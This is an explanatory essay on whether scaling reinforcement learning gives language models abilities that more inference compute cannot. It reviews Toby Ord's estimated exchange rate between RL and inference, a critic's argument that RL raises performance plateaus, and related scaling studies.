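# Can scaling reinforcement learning reach capabilities that more inference compute cannot?

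## Two ways to spend compute, and what it means for one to reach further

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Since OpenAI presented o1 in September 2024, developers have built reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") before they answer. Developers can improve such a model by spending more computing power, or compute, on reinforcement learning (RL), which is a stage of training, or on inference, which is the running of the finished model. They spend the RL compute once, but the extra inference compute every time the model is used.

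People disagree about whether RL gives anything that inference could not. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) estimated that 10,000 times more RL gives the same gain as 100 times more inference. A reply to Ord argues that RL is worth the compute because it raises the level at which extra inference stops helping. Both claims could be true of the same model, because they concern different features of one curve.

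### How a reasoning model is made

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers train a network to predict what comes next in billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model holds a great deal of information, but developers have not yet trained it to work through a problem and arrive at the right answer.

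RL supplies that training, mostly on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code that must pass tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described an unusually bare version, in which a model called R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to RL. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. A fixed rule gave a reward for a correct final result, plus a small formality (the reasoning had to stand between certain tags), and ignored how the reasoning went. The training program then compared each answer with its group:

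advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program then adjusts the network to make the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all 16 answers fail, every reward equals the average and the correctness reward provides no training signal. RL of this kind therefore needs the network to succeed at least occasionally before training.

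R1-Zero trained for 10,400 such steps with 32 questions in each, for a total of about 5.3 million graded answers. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Its answers also grew much longer during training, although the reward did not depend on length. When the developers doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in the run, both the length and the score jumped. So a before-and-after comparison like this mixes the effect of changing the network with the effect of using more inference compute on each question. Separating the two requires comparing the models at equal inference budgets.

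### How inference compute is spent

The simplest way to use more inference compute is sequentially, by letting the model go on for longer. It can extend its chain of thought, check a result, or abandon one approach and try another. Many models also work as agents, which means they can call tools. The model writes a command, a computer executes it, and the output is added to the text from which the model continues. Each round uses tokens, and the totals have become very large. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, allowed between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt on its five main benchmarks, with software that replaced older parts of the record with a summary whenever the record grew too long.

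The parallel way is to make many attempts at the same problem and choose among them. A majority vote over sampled answers raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7% with no further training. The two ways can also be combined, as in a mode of Meta's Muse Spark model where several agents reason in parallel. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the mode is meant to give users better answers without making them wait much longer.

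The usual measure for parallel attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over a benchmark. For example, on a benchmark of three problems, a model might solve the first on 50% of its attempts, the second on 5%, and the third on none.

- Pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, is (50% + 5% + 0%) / 3, or about 18%.
- Pass@10 is about 47%. The easy problem is now nearly certain to fall, and the harder one falls with probability 1 − 0.95^10, about 40%.
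- Pass@100 is about 66%, and no larger k can carry it past two thirds.

Researchers don't know the true success rates, so they estimate pass@k from samples. They draw N attempts, count the C correct ones, and calculate the probability that k attempts chosen at random from the N include no correct one. Pass@k is one minus that probability. With 10 attempts and 2 correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%, because 56 of the 120 possible trios miss both correct answers. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) applied this estimator to as many as 10,000 attempts per problem. It uses the term "coverage" for the share of problems solved at least once.

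Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, even if nobody could have identified the correct one. This is fair for formal proofs and for code with a good test suite, because a program can identify the correct attempt. For other tasks, pass@k measures what the model can produce but may be a poor guide to what a user would get.

### Why the curves look straight and then bend

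Researchers nearly always plot scores against the logarithm of compute, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor, often ten. A straight line on such a chart means that each further gain of the same size requires multiplying total compute by the same factor, even though the line looks like steady progress. The research organisation Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) makes this point against enthusiastic readings of the first o1 charts, and adds that the line typically looks straight only between scores of about 20% and 80%. Over a wide enough range the curve must be S-shaped, since no score can exceed 100%.

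For repeated attempts, the shape of the curve follows from how pass@k is calculated. A problem that a model solves once in 100 tries has about a 10% chance of being solved within 10 tries, a 63% chance within 100, and is almost certain to be solved within 1,000. On a logarithmic axis, that is a fairly abrupt step near 100. A benchmark score averages many such steps. If the problems' difficulty is spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in attempts solves about as many new problems as the last, so the average rises in a straight line. The curve is flat at the left, where hardly any problems are easy enough to solve in so few attempts, and at the right, where the solvable problems have run out. Longer chains of thought need not follow the same arithmetic, though their published curves look similar.

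A straight stretch of a curve reveals little about where the curve will bend. For example, in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to the same training runs, with RL compute on the horizontal axis. Over the fitted range, the two were often nearly indistinguishable. They diverged only when extrapolated, because the line rises indefinitely and the S-curve levels off.

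### The question as a formula

A simple S-curve is enough to state what is at issue. Let c be the inference compute allowed per problem, and let

score(c) = A / (1 + (c_half / c)^b)

Here A is the plateau that the score approaches as c grows, c_half is the compute at which the score reaches half of A, and b sets how steeply the curve climbs. With compute on a logarithmic axis, the middle of the curve is nearly straight. The slope is still 64% of its maximum at 20% of the plateau, but only 19% at 5% of the plateau. If A is 1, going from 20% to 80% takes 16^(1/b) times as much compute. Ord finds that a factor of about 100 is common for inference, which corresponds to a b of 0.6.

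*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) uses an equation of the same shape, but the resemblance can mislead because c is the compute spent on RL, with the length of the model's answers capped throughout. A is therefore an RL ceiling, the score a model approaches with more and more training at a fixed inference budget. A plateau is the score it approaches with more and more inference when training is fixed, so a model can be close to one of these limits and far from the other.

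More RL can lower c_half, so that the model reaches the same plateau with less inference, or raise A, so that the plateau is higher. These effects are very different, but a test can easily miss the difference, as an invented example shows. An old model has A = 0.5, c_half = 10 and b = 1. Further RL turns it into either a "quicker" model, which changes only c_half, to 1, or a "higher" model, which changes only A, to 0.9.

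| Inference compute c (invented units) | Old model | Quicker model (c_half = 1) | Higher model (A = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 25% | 8% |
| 10 | 25% | 45% | 45% |
| 100 | 45% | 50% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 89% |

A benchmark run at c = 10 would show that RL had raised the score from 25% to about 45%, whichever model it had produced. The exact scores are 45.5% and 45.0%, too small a difference to detect on a 100-question test, where the sampling error is about 5 points. At c = 1,000, the quicker model scores almost no higher than the old one, while the higher model scores 89%.

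The old model can match the quicker one exactly at every point of the curve by using 10 times the inference. In this case RL is a substitute for inference, and the only remaining question is how much compute each takes. There is no such fixed exchange rate between the old model and the higher one. The old model needs about twice the inference to match the higher model's score at c = 1, 9 times as much at c = 10, and 45 times as much at c = 12. The higher model reaches 50% at c = 12.5, and from there on no amount of inference lets the old model catch up. So an exchange rate measured low on the curve can be accurate and still not show where matching becomes impossible.

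RL might also make the curve steeper by raising b. At high budgets, the old model would then need an ever larger multiple of the new model's inference compute to match it, but the multiple would be finite at any given budget as long as the plateaus were equal.

To tell these cases apart, we need each model's scores at several compute budgets, and the models' budgets need to overlap. Early comparisons of o1 with its successor o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, lacked that overlap. Forethought points out that even o3's "low" setting used more than 10 times the compute of o1's low setting, and its high setting used more than 1,000 times as much. o3 scored much higher, but we can't tell from these comparisons how much of the gain came from a better curve rather than from more compute.

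### Whose plateau, and what "cannot" means

Where performance plateaus depends on both the model and the method of spending inference compute. Brown and colleagues had a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answer competition-style mathematics problems 100 times and then 10,000 times each. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Reaching that score in practice would require a perfect verifier to pick out the correct answers. When they instead chose one final answer per problem from the same samples, by majority vote or with a reward model (a second network that grades answers), accuracy nearly plateaued, and the best improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

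Even with a real verifier, how the work is organised makes a difference. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 100 agents, all running the same 27-billion-parameter model, write a formal version of a piece of mathematics. When the agents worked separately, the best one scored 19.0 out of 100. The best team scored 54.8 when they were split into ten teams of ten whose members could read one another's notes. Teams did better on 10 of the 12 tasks in the study. However, a single team's score fell when it grew from 64 to 100 agents, on all four tasks where the researchers tried this.

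The formula is an idealisation because it can only rise, whereas real scores sometimes fall. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that most of the agents improved at first as their working record grew longer, then stalled or got worse at a point that depended on both the model and the subject. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, though more and more slowly towards the end. McFadyen and colleagues warn that turn limits or timeouts in the test cause some apparent plateaus. Anyone who claims that an older model could not have reached a newer one's score therefore has to say what method it tried, because a poor method will make RL look indispensable when a better one might have closed the gap.

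For some methods, "cannot" can mean never. As the number of votes grows, a majority vote settles on the model's most probable answer, and if that answer is wrong, more votes won't correct it. But with repeated attempts and a perfect verifier, Brown and colleagues note, a model that gives every possible text some probability, however small, would eventually solve every problem. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, observe that even picking tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one particular text of 100 tokens would take on the order of 10^500 tries. For this method, A is formally 1 for almost any model, and a plateau below 1 can only describe results within realistic compute budgets.

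Sampling experiments also cannot show that a model would never solve a problem. Brown and colleagues gave Pythia models 10,000 attempts at each problem in a set from programming contests, and the models solved none. For any single problem, that result is still compatible with a success rate of about 3 in 10,000.

How much compute is affordable also changes over time. Forethought put the cost of o3's high setting on ARC-AGI at about $3,000 for a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3. In early 2025, it estimated that the cost of a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year. At that pace, a thousandfold gap would close in five years. A claim that inference compute cannot reach a capability therefore applies only to a particular model, method and budget at a particular date, unless there is a reason more compute would never help, as there is with voting.

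## The case that RL is a costly substitute for inference

Ord's argument begins with two charts from *Learning to reason with LLMs*, OpenAI's announcement of o1, which reports that the model improved steadily both with more RL and with more time spent thinking. The charts plot o1's single-attempt accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition, one against RL compute and the other against test-time compute, with compute on a logarithmic axis. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but the spacing shows that each covers a range of about 100x. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the preprint version of Ord's essay, reproduces a later copy of the charts with relative labels that confirm the range.

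### From two slopes to an exchange rate

Over that range, 100 times more inference compute raised o1's score from roughly 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. 100 times more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16 to 17 points per tenfold increase. Ord judges the RL slope to be almost exactly half the inference slope.

Half the slope sounds like half the value, but on a logarithmic axis it is much worse than that. If inference adds s points per tenfold increase and RL adds s/2, then multiplying RL compute by R gives the same gain as multiplying inference compute by I when

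s × log10(I) = (s/2) × log10(R), so I = √R

Ten times more RL compute therefore gives about the same gain as 3 times more inference compute, and 10,000 times more RL compute gives the same gain as 100 times more inference compute. The gap widens for larger gains because RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude of extra compute for any given gain.

The o1 chart covers only a 100x range of RL compute, so Ord's figure of 10,000x is an extrapolation that depends on how the line is extended. A straight line through the rounded scores gives a slope ratio of 0.55, which means RL compute would have to grow by a factor of about 4,300 to raise the score from 20% to 80%. An S-curve with a plateau of 100%, fitted to the same two scores, gives a factor of about 11,000. Ord's round number is a fair summary of the chart, but only to within a factor of two or three.

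The comparison would mean little if o1's inference curve were unusually steep, but Ord finds about the same slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, on a practice version of the AIME, and for several families of OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1. However, Ord grants that some combinations of model, method and benchmark level off below 80%, and that where the slope differs, it is often worse.

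### The checks against o3 and GPT-5

OpenAI's launch video for o3 included a training curve for o1 and o3 on another version of the AIME. The curve covers three orders of magnitude of RL training for o1 and one more for o3, and the score rises from about 26% to 88%. This 62-point gain from 10,000 times more RL is very close to the 60 points that Ord's rule predicts. The chart supports the headline figure better than the o1 chart does because it spans all four orders of magnitude.

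This reading assumes that the horizontal axis shows RL compute alone. *How far can reasoning models scale*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, argues that it probably does. If the axis showed total training compute, OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 on top of very incomplete pretraining, which would make little sense.

It is harder to know how much of the rise came from longer answers. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* describes an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning. If o3 wrote more per question than o1, part of the rise to 88% came from inference compute, and RL at a fixed answer length gains even less per unit of compute than Ord estimates.

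Ord's other check avoids this problem by comparing models at equal token counts. If o3 had 10 times as much RL as o1, it should reach the same score with about a third of the tokens, and it does on OpenAI's chart of the two models. GPT-5, released in August 2025, also needs about a third as many tokens as o3 to match its scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software.

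The o1 comparison is more informative than the GPT-5 one because the training chart gives a figure for the extra RL. Ord has no figure for GPT-5 and infers another tenfold increase from the gap itself, so that comparison is consistent with the rule but doesn't test it. New models also differ from their predecessors in pretraining, data and much else, which Ord has acknowledged inflates the apparent effect of RL. If so, the 3x gaps are upper estimates of what the extra RL contributed on these benchmarks, which strengthens the argument.

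Ord has only indirect evidence about other companies. Their models perform about as well as OpenAI's, which Ord takes as a sign that none of them gets notably better returns from RL. This inference is weak because the amount of RL each company used is unknown.

### How much of the first gains came from longer answers

Shortly before the essay on scaling, Ord had asked whether the first reasoning models improved because RL made them better at a given answer length or because it let them make good use of longer answers. Ord used Epoch AI's data for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and assumed that Anthropic had built the model from the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

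Ord drew a trend line through the reasoning model's scores at different token counts, then measured how far below that line the older model fell at its own, much smaller, token count. This gap is the gain at equal length. Ord credits inference with the rest of the improvement, from that point on the line up to the longest answers.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share credited to inference |
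|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (the hardest tier of a set of competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (a practice AIME) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longer answers used up to 30 times as many tokens as the older model's on MATH, and more than 10 times as many on GPQA Diamond. Ord adds that a straight trend line is doubtful for the practice AIME, where scores come close to the limits of the scale. But he says the gain at equal length would still be the smaller part of the improvement with any reasonable S-curve.

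Anson Ho and Arden Berg, who had analysed the same data for Epoch AI, credited about half of the improvement to RL and half to extra inference. They measured the effect of RL by switching off Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking mode. They noted that the model still wrote about twice as much as its predecessor, so their figure for RL includes some extra inference. Ord's trend line corrects for this.

The shares depend, however, on which change is counted first. Ord counts RL first, at short length, and then the extra tokens. Suppose the older model would have gained nothing from 30 times as many tokens. Counting the tokens first would then attribute none of the 34 points on MATH to them and all 34 to RL. The 28 points in the table require both the training and the tokens, so any division of them is a convention.

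Ord doesn't deny this. He describes RL as having "unlocked" the productive use of longer chains of thought, and suggests that this may be its most important legacy. The split is therefore good evidence about cost, since anyone who wants the full improvement has to pay for the tokens on every query. It is much weaker evidence that inference could have replaced RL, since extra tokens would not have helped the older model if it had no way to use them.

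### The step to 1,000,000x

Ord also compares RL with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Ord cites two earlier studies for the estimate that 100 times more training compute improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same improvement, so another step of this size would take six instead of three, or about 1,000,000 times more RL compute.

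The figure of 1,000 comes from research on systems quite unlike o1. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used AlphaZero to train neural networks entirely through self-play. The networks learned Hex, a game in which two players place pieces on a rhombic board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations and runs the network at every position, or node, it examines, so a larger tree requires more inference compute per move.

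Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest network had one layer with a single neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training, ran 1,024 matches between each pair, and converted the results into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, with perfect play set at zero.

All training used a 64-node search. To measure the effect of inference, Jones took snapshots trained on the 9×9 board and let them play with searches of 1 to 512 nodes. The network stayed the same along each curve, so all the variation came from test-time compute, as *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) points out when it reuses the data. Ten times more training compute replaced about 15 times more test-time compute. At that rate, 100 times more training compute would replace about 225 times more test-time compute, well short of 1,000.

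The other study, *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), is broader and covers several techniques, including tree search, repeated sampling and network pruning. It estimates that using two to three orders of magnitude more inference compute could save about two orders of magnitude of training compute, at least on tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or can be split into easier parts. Ord's 1,000x is the top of that inference range.

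A later paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compares language models whose training compute differs tenfold. To reach the same score on GPQA Diamond, the model with less training compute needed 1.6 million tokens and the other needed about 111,000. That ratio is about 14, slightly below Jones's 15 for Hex.

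Because the last step of the calculation squares the inference figure, these differences become large:

| Inference worth 100x more training | Basis | RL needed for the same gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100x | Villalobos and Atkinson, low end | 10,000x |
| 225x | Jones | about 50,000x |
| 1,000x | Villalobos and Atkinson, high end, used by Ord | 1,000,000x |

Ord gave 100,000x in a reply to a commenter on the essay. Another commenter guessed that RL would need between 1,000x and 10,000x to match 100x of pretraining. Even the low figures are large, but the evidence doesn't settle which is right.

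Jones's result also raises a difficulty for the argument, because it implies that poor returns can't be a general property of RL. AlphaZero has no pretraining stage and learns by RL alone, so the training compute in the Hex experiments was RL compute. In Hex, 10 times more RL compute improved play as much as 15 times more inference compute, while Ord estimates that for language models the figure is 3 times.

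Ord restricts the claim to language models, and there are good reasons not to apply the Hex figure to them. Jones increased training compute partly by using larger networks, whereas RL on a language model normally doesn't change the network's size. Hex is also one narrow task, and an agent could learn perfect play on the 9×9 board in under three hours on a single graphics card.

### Where the trade stops in Hex

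The Hex experiments also show how much a weak network gained from a great deal of search. Jones found that each network snapshot's rating followed an S-curve as search increased, so extra search eventually helped it less and less.

Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended the experiments, and found that adding search could reduce the training compute needed for a given rating by a factor of about 40 (1.6 orders of magnitude), but no further. The 225x in the table is for a hundredfold reduction in training, so it extrapolates beyond the range where the exchange worked in these experiments.

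The trade-off between training and search also changed with playing strength. At low ratings, it took about 40 times more search to replace 10 times more training. Among strong players, 40 times more training replaced only about 13 times more search. Close to perfect play, the two could no longer be traded for each other. Larger networks got past −500 Elo only with a bigger search. Within the budgets tested, each kind of compute reached ratings that the other could not.

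The tradeoff may differ for tasks whose answers are easy to check. In Villalobos and Atkinson's model, a million times more inference can replace about 1,000 times more training on programming problems with automatic tests. They have little confidence in this figure because it extrapolates over twice the range of their data, and because gains from repeated attempts leveled off on an easier mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* describes the general pattern as a tradeoff that holds over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

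This makes the step to 1,000,000x the weakest part of Ord's case. Ord treats two exchange rates as constant over ranges where, in the best-measured example, one of them changes and then disappears.

### Why RL might have a shallower slope

Ord also offers an explanation for the poor returns, which he first gave in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Pretraining gives the network feedback on every token, whereas a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information about an answer that may be thousands of tokens long. He estimates that the shift to RL cut the information available for a model to learn from in each hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

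A commenter pointed out that this explains the wrong thing. Suppose that RL needs k times as much compute as pretraining to extract the same information. The score is then

s × log10(C / k) = s × log10(C) − s × log10(k)

where C is the compute spent. If k is always 10,000, the whole curve moves four orders of magnitude to the right, but its slope is still s. A constant inefficiency makes the first gains expensive without making later gains any harder to get. For the slope to be shallower, k has to grow as training goes on.

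Ord accepted the point and replied that answer length could make k grow. While DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the model's answers lengthened at a roughly constant rate, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. Each step still produced the same number of right-or-wrong verdicts, but later steps needed more compute to get them.

The arithmetic is short. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of steps n, then total compute grows roughly as n². A hundred times more compute therefore buys only 10 times more steps. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, then

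log(n) = ½ × log(C) + a constant

and the slope against compute is half what it would have been with answers of constant length. More generally, if length grows as n^m, the slope is lower by a factor of m + 1.

So longer answers could produce a factor of two, but only relative to pretraining, where the compute per example stays constant. By Ord's figures, RL's slope is a third of pretraining's, since RL needs six orders of magnitude more compute to match what pretraining gains from two. Ord acknowledged in the exchange that the explanation would fit exactly only if inference had the same slope as pretraining. That conflicts with the 1,000x figure used to reach 1,000,000x. He was also unsure about the assumption that the score follows the logarithm of the number of steps.

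The commenter suggested two more ways RL could become less efficient. First, as accuracy approaches 100%, each verdict becomes more predictable and carries less information. A verdict that is equally likely to be right or wrong carries one bit, but one that comes out right 99% of the time carries about 0.08 bits. It isn't clear that this hurts RL more than pretraining, and developers can counter it by moving to harder problems. Second, the model may adapt too closely to its training problems, so that further training raises its score on a separate benchmark less.

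Some of these causes are more permanent than others. Developers can limit answer length, although they might lose some of the long reasoning that made RL worthwhile. They can also collect more and better training problems. The commenter expected them to do so as RL compute grew expensive, because adding compute had at first been cheaper than adding data. On this view, the slope in OpenAI's charts partly reflects how developers trained models in 2024 and early 2025.

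### How much weight the charts can bear

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes a similar point and raises a more basic concern about the data. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the axes, and Ord's slopes come from a few data points. Scaling trends are often sensitive to details that outsiders can't see.

The error matters because the exchange rate is an exponent. With a slope ratio of 0.5, RL compute must grow 10,000x to match a 100x increase in inference compute. A ratio of 0.7 would lower this to about 700x, and a ratio of 0.4 would raise it to 100,000x. Ord's second training curve makes a ratio as high as 0.7 unlikely for o1 and o3 on the AIME, but this evidence covers only one company's models and one kind of mathematics problem.

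Epoch AI also doubts that the ratio has stayed the same. When OpenAI trained o1 and o3, RL was a small part of the total cost, so the company had little reason to optimize it. Epoch AI thinks that better methods and more varied training tasks have probably made the slope steeper since then. It cites much smaller experiments by Khatri and colleagues in which one RL recipe had more than twice the slope of another. Doubling the slope would eliminate the difference Ord found between RL and inference.

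Epoch AI observes that Ord's estimates mostly concern longer reasoning and leave out other ways of using inference compute, such as choosing the best of several attempts. Including these might make the returns to inference even better than he says. Epoch AI also agrees that when more inference would let a model solve a task, it often seems more efficient than more RL.

The estimate is therefore a reasonable reading of two early models, but how far it extends beyond them is uncertain. Even perfectly measured slopes would not show where the curves level off, and almost all of Ord's comparisons lie in the middle of the scale, where a model that improves faster looks the same as one with a higher plateau.

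The charts of score against tokens are weak evidence that the extra RL mainly made o3 quicker. If o3's plateau were well above o1's, the gap between the curves should widen as scores rise, but Ord reads a single gap of about 3x. The evidence is weak because a difference in plateaus would show most clearly at budgets beyond those that OpenAI plotted.

The AIME is also unsuitable for this purpose. If both models can approach 100% with enough inference compute, their plateaus can't differ. A more informative test would use tasks on which the older model plateaus well below 100%, however much inference compute it gets. Epoch AI says that such tasks exist, and that RL has enabled models to do work that no amount of inference compute had made possible before.

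## The case that RL raises the plateau

In October 2025, soon after Ord published the essay, a reader posted a reply, accepting Ord's slopes but disputing what follows from them. The critic argues that Ord is looking at the part of the S-curve where scores are still climbing, and that extra inference compute raises scores more than extra RL compute there. But the critic says RL also raises the level at which the inference curve flattens out, and considers this the main reason to do RL.

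The critic replies that GPT-5 would still be much better than GPT-4 if both had a huge amount of inference compute, because GPT-5 levels off at a higher score. A developer has little reason to train for a task that existing models can already do with more inference, unless customers use the model so heavily that training is cheaper. The critic sees the point of RL as making models capable of tasks that existing models could not do even with massively more inference.

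This comparison is weak evidence about RL, since OpenAI changed much else between the two models, including the pretraining.

### The Grok 4 test

The critic's other example holds the pretraining constant. xAI released Grok 4, a reasoning model, in July 2025, and Ord infers from a chart in its launch video that xAI spent about as much compute on RL as on pretraining. The critic guesses that Grok 4 had at least 10,000 times more RL than the version straight out of pretraining. By Ord's rule, that much RL is worth about 100 times more inference. Would the pretrained version match Grok 4 if xAI let it run 100 times longer, or 10 times longer in 10 parallel copies?

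The critic clearly expects the answer to be no, and would ask the same question about a version of Grok 4 that xAI had tuned only as a chatbot.

The multiple of 10,000 is hard to apply to a model with no RL, since any amount of RL is infinitely more than none. The critic replies that some earlier version must have had 10,000 times less RL than the final one. A snapshot from early in the RL run would also be fairer to Ord, whose slopes come from models already in RL training. It also matters whether the model does one long run or 10 parallel ones, because parallel copies help only if something can choose among their answers.

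Even a clear no would not be enough to prove the critic's case. The critic concedes that the size of the effect is uncertain, and that if it is small, RL scaling is doomed for the reasons Ord gives. The critic is most confident that there was at least a "zero to one" effect, in which a little RL raised the plateau.

Suppose that this first bit of RL raised the plateau from 30% to 80%, and that all later RL only let the model reach 80% with fewer tokens. Grok 4 would then beat its pretrained version at any budget, but the next 10,000-fold increase in RL would only substitute for inference, and inefficiently by Ord's estimate. To rule this out, xAI would have to compare two snapshots that can both reason at length, such as one from 1% of the way through the RL run and one from the end, and give both very large inference budgets. None of the charts in Ord's essay shows such a comparison.

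### Ord's answer

Ord replied that most of RL's benefit comes from the longer reasoning it makes productive, as his analysis of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had suggested, and that this reasoning adds to the cost of every use. RL therefore does not avoid a future in which the cost per use rises by a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000.

Ord's answer implies that running Grok 4's pretrained version 100 times longer would probably not match the trained model, though he did not make this prediction himself. This follows if a model needs RL before it can use long reasoning well. In that case, the rule that 10,000 times more RL equals 100 times more inference can hold only between models that have already learned to reason at length.

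Ord had written the essay with other opponents in mind. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had told him that RL makes models much better at the same token budget. Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, had argued that the growth in token budgets was a one-off and that further gains would come from scaling RL. He believes his evidence clearly refutes both arguments.

It is stronger against Hendrycks's claim, at least for the first reasoning models, where the gains at equal length were small. Evidence on You's claim is more mixed. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million. So the number of tokens needed to reach a given level of ability can fall quickly, even while developers use more tokens to reach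 new levels.

Elsewhere in the discussion, Ord put a number on RL's direct contribution. In his simple model, developers scale inference by twice as many orders of magnitude as RL, and each order of magnitude of inference is worth twice as much. RL then accounts for one part in five, or 20%, of the total gain. The calculation amounts to

gain = s × log10(I) + (s/2) × log10(R)

where I and R are the multiples of inference and RL compute. In a sum like this, more of one term can always make up for less of the other, so the model has no room for a plateau. But if RL determines how much inference a model can put to use, as Ord himself says, the two gains depend on each other. The 20% is then a fair estimate of what RL adds at a fixed token count, and a poor estimate of what developers would lose without it.

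### What they agree on, and what still divides them

The critic found Ord's answer reasonable but thought it differed from the essay. The essay said that RL scaling would stop being cheap after another tenfold increase, and suggested that developers "may have lost" the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. The critic read these passages as a forecast that progress would slow within a few years. The critic thought most people already held the milder view that models will keep taking on harder tasks but need ever longer reasoning to do them.

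Ord granted that the line about intelligence came across more strongly than he had intended. In the preprint that followed in November, he softened both passages. He now writes that developers "may be losing" the ability, and he allows for another jump or two from 10 or 100 times more RL, rather than one jump from 10 times more. He still expects progress to slow, but his main claim is that growth in compute will contribute less to progress than it used to, whatever happens to the other causes of progress.

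Ord uses the word "intelligence" to separate RL from inference. He writes that extra inference improves results by giving a model more time, and does not make it more intelligent. In those terms, an RL run that raised the plateau would turn compute into intelligence, since the older model would fall short however much time it had. Ord doesn't deny that RL can do this, and he notes that it has carried systems past the human level with methods that weren't in their training data. He objects that, for language models, the returns grow too slowly with compute.

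The critic then predicted that another three orders of magnitude of RL would help at least as much as the last three, largely by making even longer reasoning productive. This puzzled Ord, since the critic seemed to be conceding that RL matters mostly because it enables inference scaling. Ord doubted that they disagreed at all and said he had never claimed that developers would stop doing RL.

By this point Ord and the critic agreed that RL makes longer reasoning useful, that users must pay for this reasoning, and that developers will soon find RL harder to scale. Until then, the critic noted, companies could assign more of their existing compute to it. But the two still disagreed about whether customers would pay for the extra tokens and how much more reasoning the next round of RL would make useful. The critic offered no measurements for the prediction about the next three orders of magnitude,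 and Ord's slopes can't test it.

Part of that disagreement may come from using "inference scaling" for two different things. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, separates them. A model may use more compute because it takes on tasks that would also take a person longer, or because it spends more relative to what a person would cost on the same task. Suppose a model spends $5 on a job for which a person would charge $100. If RL enables it to spend $50 on a job for which a person would charge $1,000, the inference bill is 10 times higher but still 5% of the human price. If it spends $50 on the original job, the share rises to 50%. The critic has the larger jobs in mind, while Ord's o1 chart shows rising spending on a fixed set of problems.

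### Tasks that no amount of inference had reached

Epoch AI accepts much of each position. It agrees with the critic about newly possible tasks, citing many of the tasks used by METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long those tasks take humans.

It also agrees with Ord that RL makes such tasks possible largely by teaching the model to use longer outputs, including reasoning, tool calls and written work. Harder tasks often need more steps, and RL doesn't seem to pack more steps into a single forward pass, the one run of the network that produces a token. Epoch AI adds that how much reasoning a model can do in a single pass appears to be growing exponentially, but that RL doesn't seem to be the cause. If this is right, someone who wants a newly possible task done has to pay for a long output, at least at first.

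Epoch AI's claim that no amount of inference would have been enough is a judgement, though. Epoch AI describes no experiment in which an older model failed one of these tasks with an enormous inference budget. METR's curves of success against cost are the natural place to look for such a result. The claim is plausible because there are good reasons for extra inference to stop helping.

### When nothing can pick out the right answer

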